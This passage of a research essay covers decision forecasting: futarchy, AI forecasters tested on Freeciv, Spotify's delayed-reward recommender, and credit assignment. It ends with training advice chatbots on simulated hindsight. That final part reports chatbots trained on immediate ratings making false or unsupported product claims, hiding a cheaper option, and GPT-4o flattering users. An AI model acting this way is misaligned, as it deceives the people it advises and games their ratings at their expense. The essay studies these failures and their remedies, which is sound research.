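Making a few decisions at random also does little by itself, because most of the bets still settle on decisions that depended on the economy. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* shows that randomizing a share ε of decisions shrinks the link between the decision and the economy only to 1 − ε times its original size. Randomizing 5% of decisions cuts the gap from 24 points to 22.8. Cutting it to 2.4 would require randomizing 90% of them, and officials would then hardly be using the market.

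Randomly dropping a change, as Hanson suggests, is less disruptive than randomly making one. In the example, this works only if bets on non-adoption count solely when the policy was dropped at random, a condition that a reader raised in a comment on Hanson's essay. Both prices are then 52%, because both describe economies in which the government wanted to adopt the policy. Comparing them gives the policy's effect only in cases where officials would choose it, but that is often what an official wants to know.

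Dynomight prefers to roll a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and officials do what they like, including acting on the market's forecasts. On 20, the bets count and officials flip a coin to decide. Both prices in the example are then 40%, and a policy that cut the risk of recession by 10 points would produce prices of 30% and 40%. If officials would otherwise have adopted that policy every time, the coin flip would prevent it in 2.5% of cases, raising the average risk of recession by only a quarter of a point. But Dynomight admits that a government cannot sensibly decide on a no-fly zone by flipping a coin.

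The rule also wastes most of the bets. Telling apart the two forecasters in the introduction, who said 60% and 70%, took about 750 resolved questions. If only one question in twenty counted, it would take about 15,000. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests letting bets count in only 0.1% of cases. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken.) To keep traders interested, an organizer who would normally spend $10,000 on attracting them would have to offer $10 million, but would get it back 99.9% of the time. The essay proposes that an insurer could cover this for slightly more than $10,000. Commenters doubted that traders would tie up so much money in bets that would almost certainly be refunded.

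Manipulation is also cheap when bets rarely settle. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of a low-quality contractor bidding for government work. A coin flip decides 1% of cases, and otherwise officials choose the bidder with the higher market price 80% of the time. A contractor who pushes up its own price will win the contract through the market 79% of the time but lose its bets only 0.5% of the time. It could risk almost 160 times the value of the contract and still come out ahead on average. Attracting honest traders to bet against it would take very large subsidies.

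The essay also claims that once officials act on the prices, traders will go back to pricing the link between the decision and the economy. That seems wrong when bets count only after a coin flip, because traders then earn nothing by predicting what officials would otherwise have done. The prices in the example therefore stay at 40%. Manipulation is a stronger objection than this one.

Letting the market decide keeps the officials' private knowledge out of the decision, and it works in the example if the traders know nothing about the economy either. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders could create a new link between approval and crisis. If they all believe that markets approve bailouts only when a crisis is coming, the price conditional on a bailout falls and the market rejects it, even if it would help. The essay's mathematical model assumes this belief,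 so it shows what would follow but not how often markets would form it. Hanson drew a range of possible cases and considers selection bias rare overall.

There is little real-world evidence. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether new car features would interest customers if the company tested them. Features that traded at low and middling prices did worse than traders expected. The essay attributes this to selection, because traders may have assumed that Ford would test only promising features. But some markets covered features that Ford never showed to customers. Ford may have cancelled those bets instead of settling them, which could also explain the prices.

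### AI forecasters and conditional questions

An AI forecaster needs no traders or refunds, so it avoids some of the practical problems of a market. But skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. According to Alexander, who gives no figures, FRI tested models on conditional questions around November 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question means.

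The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, and would not guess whether it had passed the average smart person. FRI is working on an experiment that should give a better measure within a few months.

Even a perfect conditional forecaster would report 52% and 28% in the example, although the policy does not change the risk of recession. Some experts suggested to Alexander that a causal forecast is a combination of many conditional ones. In the example, a model would forecast the risk of recession with and without the policy in a weak economy (60% both times) and in a strong one (20% both times). It would then average the results for the two economies, giving each its original weight of one half, and get 40% both with and without the policy. Ten yes-or-no background factors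 would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for a model. However, the answer is only as good as the list of factors, and no studies have tested how well such methods work.

In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch says that its AI makes causal forecasts when four assumptions hold: one person makes the decision, the AI has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. The assumption about context matters most in the example, because an official who tells the AI that the economy is weak will get 60% for both options. It is also the hardest to satisfy, since officials rarely write down everything that influences them. FutureSearch sells these forecasts, so its claim that the system is empirically validated needs an outside check.

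Another of the company's pages, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, describes how its system forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent. This is sensible but does not separate cause from selection, because forecasts of 52% and 28% are consistent with each other and with an overall risk of 40% whichever explains the gap.

### Changing one thing in a saved game

To score causal forecasts properly, a tester needs to see what happens both with and without the decision. FRI uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on the *Civilization* series, in which players build cities, develop technology and fight wars over hundreds of turns. A tester can save a game, continue it once as it is and once with a single change, and compare the outcomes.

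In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), computer players start a game, and the forecaster receives a report on the first 60 turns, with about 300 lines of tables and events plus six maps. The forecaster then answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilization called the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The simulation has already produced the answers, but the forecaster can't see them. There are 4,655 yes-or-no questions from 11 games, and 2,310 that ask for a number.

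On ordinary questions about these games, the average Brier scores of nine models ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did worse than if it had always answered 50%. The models almost never misread the report, so almost all their errors came from forecasting. Across 30 models, those that did better on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions also tended to do better here, but the link was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.43.

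For causal questions, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game and either switched one civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. They told the model about the change and scored its forecast against what happened in the changed game. In ordinary play, a civilization must first discover the technology The Republic, so those that become republics may differ from the rest, as governments that adopt the policy do in the example. That difference doesn't matter when the tester makes the switch.

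After learning of the change, all nine models made forecasts that were, on average, more accurate for the changed games than their original ones. Their Brier scores improved by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

A control test with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, is less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when Lee and colleagues added an "if" clause that changed nothing, so the wording alone did not worsen its forecasts. When the clause instead specified the switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than always answering 50%. This is consistent with the other models' gains, because a model can improve on its old forecast and still predict the changed world badly.

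Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations. They cover only two kinds of change, and nobody has yet compared models with people on them. A trial with 10 people used only ordinary questions, and the group's average forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the options.

Each changed game also ran only once, so chance still affects the result. Lee and colleagues propose running the same starting point many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event occurs. For an event with about an even chance, 100 runs with the change and 100 without would measure the effect with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and 400 of each would reduce it to about 3.5 points. Governments can't collect such data on a real recession because they can't rerun it.

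The released benchmark does not yet include questions about how often events occur together across many games played without intervention. With such questions, a tester could ask a model about civilizations that became republics in ordinary play and about civilizations that were switched to republics by intervention, and check whether the model's answers differ when they should.

It is unclear how far good results in the game Freeciv would carry over to real decisions. Freeciv has fixed rules and its computer players follow simple scripts, while people change their behavior when a government changes its policy. Alexander argues that the real world is harder to forecast, but that causal questions might add a similar amount of difficulty in both. Nobody has tested this, and a model could learn what a republic does in Freeciv without getting better at judging a stimulus package.

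## Credit for decisions made long before the result: a podcast recommender that waits sixty days

A tester can replay a game of Freeciv with one decision changed, but a decision outside a simulation happens once, and its result may arrive months later, mixed with the results of other decisions. The audio streaming service Spotify faces a milder form of this problem. When it recommends a podcast, it cares how much the user will listen over the next sixty days, but it has to keep recommending podcasts in the meantime.

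*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) described a way to learn from a recommendation before the sixty days are over. It measured a show's success by the number of days on which users returned to it in the 59 days after first listening. Averages varied widely among new shows, with the middle half between 2.6 and 4.6 days. Clicks arrive within seconds but measure curiosity, and a show with an attractive title may get many first listens and few returns. But waiting for the full result leaves the system with no information about a new show for two months.

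### Updating an estimate every day

The system starts with an estimate for each new show and a range of uncertainty around it, both based on 200 older shows with complete sixty-day records. It also learns from those records how closely early listening tracks later listening, so it can revise its estimate as each day's data arrive.

A simplified example uses one early measure. Suppose that shows average 4 return days over the whole period, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between shows. In the first week they average 1 return day, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between shows. The two figures have a correlation of 0.8, so their covariance is 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.48. Individual users vary around their show's first-week average with a variance of 2.25. Now 100 users try a new show and return on 1.6 days in the first week, 0.6 more than expected:

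new estimate = old estimate + covariance ÷ (variance between shows + user variance ÷ number of users) × surprise
= 4 + 0.48 ÷ (0.16 + 2.25 ÷ 100) × 0.6
= 5.6

The uncertainty also shrinks, from a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.0. With 10 users, the estimate would rise to only 4.7, because the good first week could more easily be luck. With a million users, the standard deviation would still be 0.9, because the first week does not fully predict how people will listen in the seventh.

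The real system uses 59 daily records instead of one weekly figure. Like the surrogate index in the job-training study, it predicts a late result from early ones, but it revises the prediction daily and tracks how uncertain the prediction is. McDonald and colleagues calculated that eight days of listening, measured across very many users, would explain half of the variation between shows in the sixty-day result, and a month would explain 95%.

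The uncertainty matters because the system must also decide which shows to try. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. The system uses Thompson sampling. For each recommendation, it draws a random number from every show's range of plausible results and picks the show with the highest draw. This method rarely picks shows that are almost certainly poor, but it picks uncertain ones often enough to test them.

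### Waiting, guessing early, or doing both

McDonald and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on real listening records from another 200 shows. They compared it with a version that waited sixty days for each result, and with one that looked only at whether users came back the day after first listening. The waiting version had almost no information to guide its choices for the first two months. The next-day version did about as well as the new method for a month and then stopped improving, because the shows that did best on the second day were not the best over sixty days. The new method came close to a version that saw all sixty days of results immediately, which would be impossible in practice.

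Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in a longer paper with the same short title, *Impatient Bandits*, found that the method's advantage comes from starting estimates learned from older shows. When they replaced those estimates with generic ones, the method did no better than waiting. It can therefore shorten the wait for a new show only when full sixty-day results for older shows are available.

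They also simulated a catalogue of 60 shows in which a new show replaced the oldest one every day. Over 340 days, the new method lost less than half as much listening as either alternative, with losses measured against always recommending the best show. The waiting version had little chance of doing well in this test because each show left the catalogue at about the time its first complete results arrived.

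Spotify then ran a two-month experiment that randomly assigned hundreds of millions of users to the new model or to an older one trained only on first listens from at least sixty days earlier. Per appearance on screen, recently released shows got nearly 30% more first listens under the new model and over 50% more days of listening in the following sixty days. Across all shows, days of listening rose by 7%, although first listens fell slightly. Spotify has since extended a version of the method to all users.

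The gain for new shows is large partly because the older model had no information about individual new shows and gave them all the same default value. The live system ranked shows by its best estimates, without the random draws, so the experiment supports the daily updating but does not test Thompson sampling.

### A long delay and a shortage of results

Delay and scarcity often occur together, but they have different costs. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a recommender loses on average by not always choosing the best show. When early listening reveals nothing and the system has to wait for full results, the limit is, apart from a small rounding error:

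average loss per recommendation ≤ A × D ÷ T + B ÷ √(T × m)

D is the delay in days, T is the number of days the system has run, and m is the number of recommendations per day. A and B depend on how many shows there are and how much listening varies, but not on the delay.

The delay appears only in the first term, which works like a one-time loss at the start. With a 60-day delay, D ÷ T is 1 on day 60 but only 0.1 on day 600. The second term is the loss due to noise, and it shrinks as the total number of recommendations grows, however late their results arrive. For a fixed catalogue, a long delay therefore matters little in the end. Spotify's difficulty is that the 60-day wait begins again with every new show.

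Each recommendation also has its own result, as a forecast does. A company that makes many decisions in a year and sees one profit figure has the different problem of working out how much each decision contributed, which would remain even if the figure arrived instantly.

### Twelve decisions and one annual figure

Suppose a shop chooses between two promotions every January by tossing a coin. The better one adds an average of d to January's profit, and the profit otherwise varies by chance with variance s². After n Januaries, half with each promotion, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 2s ÷ √n. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires d to be about 2.8 standard errors, so:

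n = 31 × s² ÷ d²

Now suppose the shop sees only the total profit over T months, and each month adds its own independent variation. The variance of the total is T × s², so:

n = 31 × T × s² ÷ d²

The shop needs T times as many annual figures as January figures. If d is $5,000 and s is $10,000, it needs about 125 January figures or about 1,500 annual ones. One shop would take 1,500 years to collect that many annual figures, though a chain of 1,500 similar shops could collect them in one year.

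The factor of twelve assumes that the months vary independently. If a strong economy lifts them together, so that any two months have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the annual total is 38 times that of one month.

The shop can compare the promotions much better if it tosses the coin once a year and keeps the chosen promotion all year. If the better promotion adds $5,000 every month, the annual totals differ by $60,000, against a standard deviation of about $35,000, and ten years are enough to detect the difference. An annual figure is a far better check on a policy that the shop follows all year than on any single decision within the year.

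In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove a related result for a learner that must find good choices for each of H steps from past records. When the records contain one noisy total score per episode, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to H⁴. With a score for every step, the known minimum grows as H³. The extra factor of H is unavoidable even with only two options per step and no uncertainty about what each leads to, so it comes purely from adding the scores together.

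Some results are much less informative than a total. A rocket launch may succeed only if every step goes right, and a failure does not reveal which step went wrong. Ren and Xie show that in the hardest cases of this kind, the number of recorded attempts needed doubles with each added step. By their formula, getting the expected shortfall in the success rate below one in eight can take more than 1,000 attempts with 12 steps and more than 268 million with 30.

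### Four ways to assign credit

Reinforcement learning has several methods for tracing a result back to the actions behind it. The simplest is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor such as 0.9 for every step between it and the action. Rewards far in the future then add little noise. With a factor of 0.9, an endless series of equally variable rewards adds about as much noise as five undiscounted ones. But a real benefit that arrives 50 steps later counts for only 0.5% of its value. Discounting also needs interim results, because applying it to a single annual figure just makes that figure smaller.

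A learned value estimate is a model that predicts future reward from the current situation. An action's credit is its immediate reward, plus the predicted future reward afterwards, minus the predicted future reward beforehand. Suppose a shop's model predicts $400,000 in profit for the year before a January promotion. After the promotion, January's profit and the new prediction for the other months add up to $430,000. The promotion gets $30,000 of credit, which a warehouse fire in December does not change. The credit is only as accurate as the model, which must learn from complete years. Spotify's daily estimates work in much the same way.

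Another approach divides the final reward among the earlier steps. RUDDER, a method from 2019, trains a model to predict the final result from everything that has happened so far. It then credits each step with the amount by which that step changed the prediction. If a chess program's predicted chance of winning jumps when it captures a queen, most of the credit for a later victory goes to the capture. A simpler version fits a value for each kind of action so that the values in each episode add up as closely as possible to that episode's total reward.

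Hindsight credit assignment asks how much more likely an action looks once the result is known. Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella on half of all rainy days and stays dry 90% of the time with it and 10% of the time without it. The commuter then stays dry on half of rainy days overall, and on 90% of those dry days had the umbrella. The weight for the umbrella is the probability of having taken it given the result, divided by the probability beforehand:

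weight = 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8

Multiplying the average reward of 0.5 by this weight gives 0.9, the chance of staying dry with an umbrella. For a result the umbrella doesn't affect, such as a late train, the weight is 1 for both choices, so the umbrella gets neither credit nor blame.

*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) fixes a weakness in COCOA, a 2023 version of this method. COCOA reweighted later rewards in this way but credited each action with the full reward that arrived immediately after it, including the noise. The new method, R-HCA, reweights the immediate reward too.

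R-HCA was tested on a 50-step problem in which only the first action matters. The right choice gives a reward of 0.02 at the end and the wrong one gives −0.02, while the steps in between give random rewards unrelated to the choice. These give the total reward a standard deviation of about 0.7. By the formula used for the shop, detecting the 0.04 difference from the total alone would take about 9,600 episodes. R-HCA learned the right choice faster than COCOA and faster than standard methods built on learned value estimates.

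In another test, a paddle had to catch a falling object but could move only during the first few steps. R-HCA did best when the paddle froze early and the rewards in between were very noisy. A standard method did better in nearly every setting with less noise. It also beat R-HCA by a wide margin in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the hindsight model performed poorly there because each reward depended on several things at once, including speed, tilt and leg contact. Annual profit also depends on several things at once.

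The hindsight method succeeded on the 50-step problem because it received each reward separately and could learn that only the last one depended on the first action. If it had received only the sum, the weights would have stayed close to 1 for both choices, and no other method of assigning credit could have recovered the information missing from the sum.

### The theorem that outcomes are enough

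Many researchers have assumed that learning from final outcomes is fundamentally harder than learning from feedback on each step, and have paid people to mark AI reasoning line by line. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it is no harder, up to factors that are polynomial in the number of steps. They estimate a reward for each step by fitting the totals, as in the simpler version of spreading rewards back. When totals lie between 0 and 1, the error in the predicted value of a policy is at most proportional to:

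√(H³ × C × log(number of candidate reward models ÷ δ) ÷ n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded episodes, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, how well the records represent the choices under evaluation. Suppose past managers tossed a coin each month to choose between two promotions, and a company wants to know what would happen if it always chose the first. The new policy would choose the first promotion twice as often as the managers did, so C is 2.

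Before this proof, researchers worried that the records would have to cover whole sequences of choices. Twelve months of the first promotion in a row would occur by chance in only one year out of 4,096, so the measure for whole sequences is 4,096 instead of 2. Jia and colleagues show that covering the individual steps is enough. Their proof deals with errors that cancel out, such as when a model gives January's promotion too much credit and February's too little. Records that combine the January and February choices in many ways expose these errors, because the errors don't cancel in every combination.

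The theorem is compatible with the shop's factor of 12, because 12 is a polynomial factor. Theorists care mainly about the difference between 12 and 4,096, but even a factor of 12 is too large for a company that gets one result a year.

The guarantee is also weaker for a learner that gathers its own data by trial and error. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that works well when the situations the learner could reach are not too varied. But it also constructs a two-step problem where, with feedback only at the end, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With feedback after each step, the number of attempts grows only with the square of the number of features.

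### Why one-off decisions fall outside the theorem

A company's decision about whether to merge with a rival violates almost every assumption of the theorem, which requires many independent episodes that follow the same rules. With 12 steps, a coverage of 2 and a permitted error of 0.1, the H³ × C part of the bound alone comes to about 350,000 episodes. Learners usually need fewer in practice than such a guarantee requires, but the company has only one. Other companies' mergers provide more episodes, but they took place in different industries and decades, under different competition laws.

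Coverage also fails. If no company in a comparable position ever turned down such a merger, the records contain no outcomes for refusing, and C is infinite. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help.

The theorem also assumes that the recorded situation contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. If trust between two chief executives makes mergers more likely and companies better run, it would confound the records, because nobody writes it down.

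Finally, the theorem treats the result as the sum of separate contributions from each step, but strategic decisions often depend on one another. A new factory may be worth a lot if a merger goes through and nothing if it doesn't, so neither decision has a separate value that a model could learn from the totals.

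## Training an advice chatbot on simulated consequences

A merger happens once, while a shopping chatbot gives advice in thousands of conversations, and each purchase has its own result. But companies usually ask customers to rate the advice when the conversation ends, before the customers have used what they bought. A customer who has just ordered a television can rate only how well they expect it to work, and the chatbot has shaped that expectation.

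In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that these comparisons teach a chatbot to raise false hopes. If an overoptimistic reply wins, the chatbot becomes more optimistic.

Similarly, an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that a combination of changes may have caused this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, so OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had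 focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) flagged conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could weaken people's control over their own lives in ways they would regret. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

### From a conversation to a rating

Liang and colleagues' remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, adds a simulated result before the rating:

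1. A language model plays a customer with a particular need, such as a television that can play 3D films, and asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer cannot.
2. The simulated customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A world model, which is a language model that predicts what happens next, reports whether the purchase meets the need.
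4. The simulated customer compares the service at two stores, taking the results into account, and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give advice like that of the preferred store.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots on immediate ratings, which leave out the third step.

### Whose beliefs determine the rating

The argument for the method depends on two definitions of the value of advice. Let s be the facts that matter, such as whether a television plays 3D films, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. One definition is U(s, z), the benefit the customer can expect given those facts and what someone in that state of mind would do.

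foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the facts as the customer believes them to be
hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over the facts as the world model estimates them

The customer's state of mind affects both values because it determines what the customer buys. In the foresight value, it also determines how good the purchase seems.

Suppose a customer wants a television that plays 3D films, and the only one for sale has a 30% chance of doing so. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot claims that the television plays 3D films, the customer becomes 95% sure of it and buys the television. The foresight value, based on the customer's belief, is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value, based on the actual odds, is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the chatbot admits that the feature is not listed, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0.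 The unsupported claim therefore gets a higher rating than the admission when customers rate the chatbot immediately, but a lower one on average when they rate it in hindsight.

Even if the world model wrongly puts the chance at 45%, the false claim still has a value of −0.10. The chatbot cannot raise this estimate as long as the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt. But it can push the customer's estimate towards 100%, and training on immediate ratings rewards it for doing so.

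A large enough error in the world model would still lead training to reward the false claim, which would have a value of 0.20 at an estimate of 60%. The chatbot can't change the estimate, but it can learn to recommend the products that the world model overrates, much as a search through many backtests finds the strategies that happened to fit past prices.

Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings ratings closer to the true long-term benefit. If the rater sees the results of N further steps, the error in comparing two advisers is at most:

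γᴺ⁺¹ × R ÷ (1 − γ)

R is the range of possible rewards at each step, and γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. However, the proof does not allow for errors in the simulated results, so it supports waiting for real results more than simulating them. An earlier workshop version of *RLHS* likewise found that delaying human feedback helps on its own. Liang and colleagues used simulation because letting real people suffer the results of bad advice is costly and ethically difficult.

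### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

The experiments covered advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each option had a price and eight features, and the chatbot's table listed each feature as present, absent or unspecified. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and wrote 1,200 test scenarios. The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and served as the world model.

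True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product did not meet the need. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If two televisions play 3D films and cost $1,475 and $1,807, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.82.

The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. Liang and colleagues used two training methods, PPO and DPO. In PPO, the chatbot keeps writing new replies and a trained model scores them. DPO trains the chatbot directly on the fixed set of comparisons.

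| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate ratings, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight, PPO, with the chatbot's original model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. An average true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought a product that did not meet their need. When it was trained with simulated hindsight, both rose, though a true utility of 0.18 is modest, since a chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would score 0. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

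Replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. This supports the claim that the world model does not have to be very accurate, at least for these tasks.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines what the chatbots trained on immediate ratings told customers. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B about the cheapest product in each scenario. When the table did not show whether the product had the feature the customer wanted, the share of replies claiming it did rose from 20.9% before training to 84.5% after. When the table showed the feature was absent, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to each claim. They concluded that training had loosened the link between the model's estimates and its claims, mostly without confusing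 it about the facts.

Training also affected performance on tasks other than shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, which check whether a model makes things up, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with simulated hindsight.

Simulated hindsight did not remove every incentive to mislead. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The table listed suitable models for $950 and $770, but the chatbot recommended the $950 one as the only suitable option. The customer bought it, and it met the need. Customers learned only about the product they had bought, so this customer did not find out about the cheaper dishwasher. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the rater the full facts, which brought satisfaction and utility closer together. That is possible in a simulation, but real customers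 rarely learn how the alternatives would have turned out.

### Real people, invented purchases

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each participant was assigned a need, questioned one of the chatbots about three products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the need, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

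| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. They correlated with true utility for the hindsight version, which was mostly truthful, but showed no significant correlation for the other.

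These results show that the gain does not depend on simulated customers judging simulated results. But the participants chose from a short menu of questions, had no money at stake and typically finished in about five minutes, so the study shows the effect of telling people a result, but not the effect of experiencing it.

### Customers who are too easy to persuade

The tasks suited the method because the answers were already in a table. The world model mostly had to look up one feature of one product, so even a weak model could do it fairly well. Simulating the customer is harder, and the argument about harmless errors does not cover it. Unlike the world model, the simulated customer has to read the conversation to choose, so the chatbot's words can influence its errors.

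Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, measured such errors using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their child. Payment records showed that 793 of the customers made a purchase. At several points in 374 of the conversations, Chen gave a language model everything said so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages.

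The simulation was nearly right for people who later bought. Among those who did not buy, 25.1% of real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. For example, where one real parent wrote "Busy," the simulated parent asked about the price. The gap was widest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made all the simulated customers more resistant, including those standing in for people who went on to buy.

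Chen's evidence comes from one service and relies on a model's classifications, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulated users too cooperative and too uniformly positive in their feedback.

If the customer in simulated hindsight buys too readily, false claims lead to more bad purchases than they would in reality. Training then penalizes those claims more heavily, which does little harm. But pressure to buy a suitable product also succeeds too often. Liang and colleagues' utility measure counts every suitable purchase as a benefit, so a chatbot could raise its score by pressing hesitant customers.

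Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants each. The simulated customer's preference between two stores matched the majority's every time, and 95% of its actions matched too. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though, and a simulator that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would match all ten about 6% of the time. The study also assigned participants their needs, so they had less reason than real customers to lose interest and leave.

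### Advice with no table behind it

If someone asks whether to leave a job, the answer can't be looked up in a table. A world model would have to forecast that person's life with and without the job, and AI forecasters are still weak at such conditional questions. The hindsight value would then also be a prediction, made by the model instead of the user.

This would still train the adviser to report its estimates honestly, because it would gain nothing by exaggerating. But it would not correct mistakes that the adviser and the simulator share. If both learned from texts that overrate a certain diet, the adviser would sincerely recommend it, the simulator would predict weight loss, and the advice would be rated highly.

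In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try simulation on such open-ended advice. A language model lists events that could follow from an answer, then events that could follow from those, and rates how likely and how severe each one is. It then describes how the events would affect particular groups, such as small business owners. The adviser uses this feedback to revise its answer, and the researchers can train it to prefer the revised answers.

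The revised answers won most comparisons on existing safety tests. With Vicuna, an open model, as the adviser, they beat answers from an ordinary step-by-step prompt 95% of the time on one test and 61% on another. The tests measure how safe an answer seems, not whether the predicted events would happen, so Sun and colleagues may have made the adviser more cautious without making it better at predicting consequences.

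### Asking people weeks later

The alternative is to follow real people after they get advice, which much research on AI advice doesn't do. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), for instance, measured how good people thought the advice was and left adherence and later well-being to future trials.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the advice, but the group's well-being was no better than the control group's. The difference was −0.02 on a combined questionnaire score, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

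Straight after the conversation, the advice group felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies, but the gap later disappeared. Measuring only at that point would have misled in the opposite direction from the shopping ratings.

Participants who followed the advice gained more well-being than those who did not, but people who followed suggestions about their hobbies gained at least as much. The difference between followers and non-followers therefore does not prove that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that motivated people may both follow advice and feel better anyway. A chatbot trained on followers' reports could be rewarded for improvements that came from its users' motivation.

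*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) finds the same difficulty in a four-week study of chatbot use by Fang and colleagues. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the types of conversation the researchers assigned had no significant effect.

Random assignment avoids this confounding and makes it possible to compare versions of an adviser. Luettgau and colleagues gave the chatbot personal information about a random half of the advice group. At the follow-up, that half scored 0.05 higher on well-being than the other half, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.08. It scored no higher than the control group. The trial needed about two thousand people and several weeks to detect the difference between the halves, whereas Liang and colleagues trained on 10,000 simulated comparisons per task. For most developers, real follow-up is more practical for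 checking a finished adviser than for training one. A company with hundreds of millions of users could use it for both, as Spotify did with podcasts.

The trial was also limited because it relied on people's own reports, tested a single conversation, and had no group that did not talk to an AI.

An adviser can also influence its own rating when the rating is delayed. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI over three weeks or used no AI. The sycophantic group had a weaker preference than the neutral group for asking friends and family for advice over asking an AI. The difference was small, 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, but it lasted all three weeks and seemed to come from feeling understood rather than from greater certainty.

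A company that rewarded long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposed, could therefore still reward flattery. Flattery has less influence on whether a customer returns a television, but advice about a friendship has no similar outcome to check.

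## Overseeing an AI adviser before its advice can be scored

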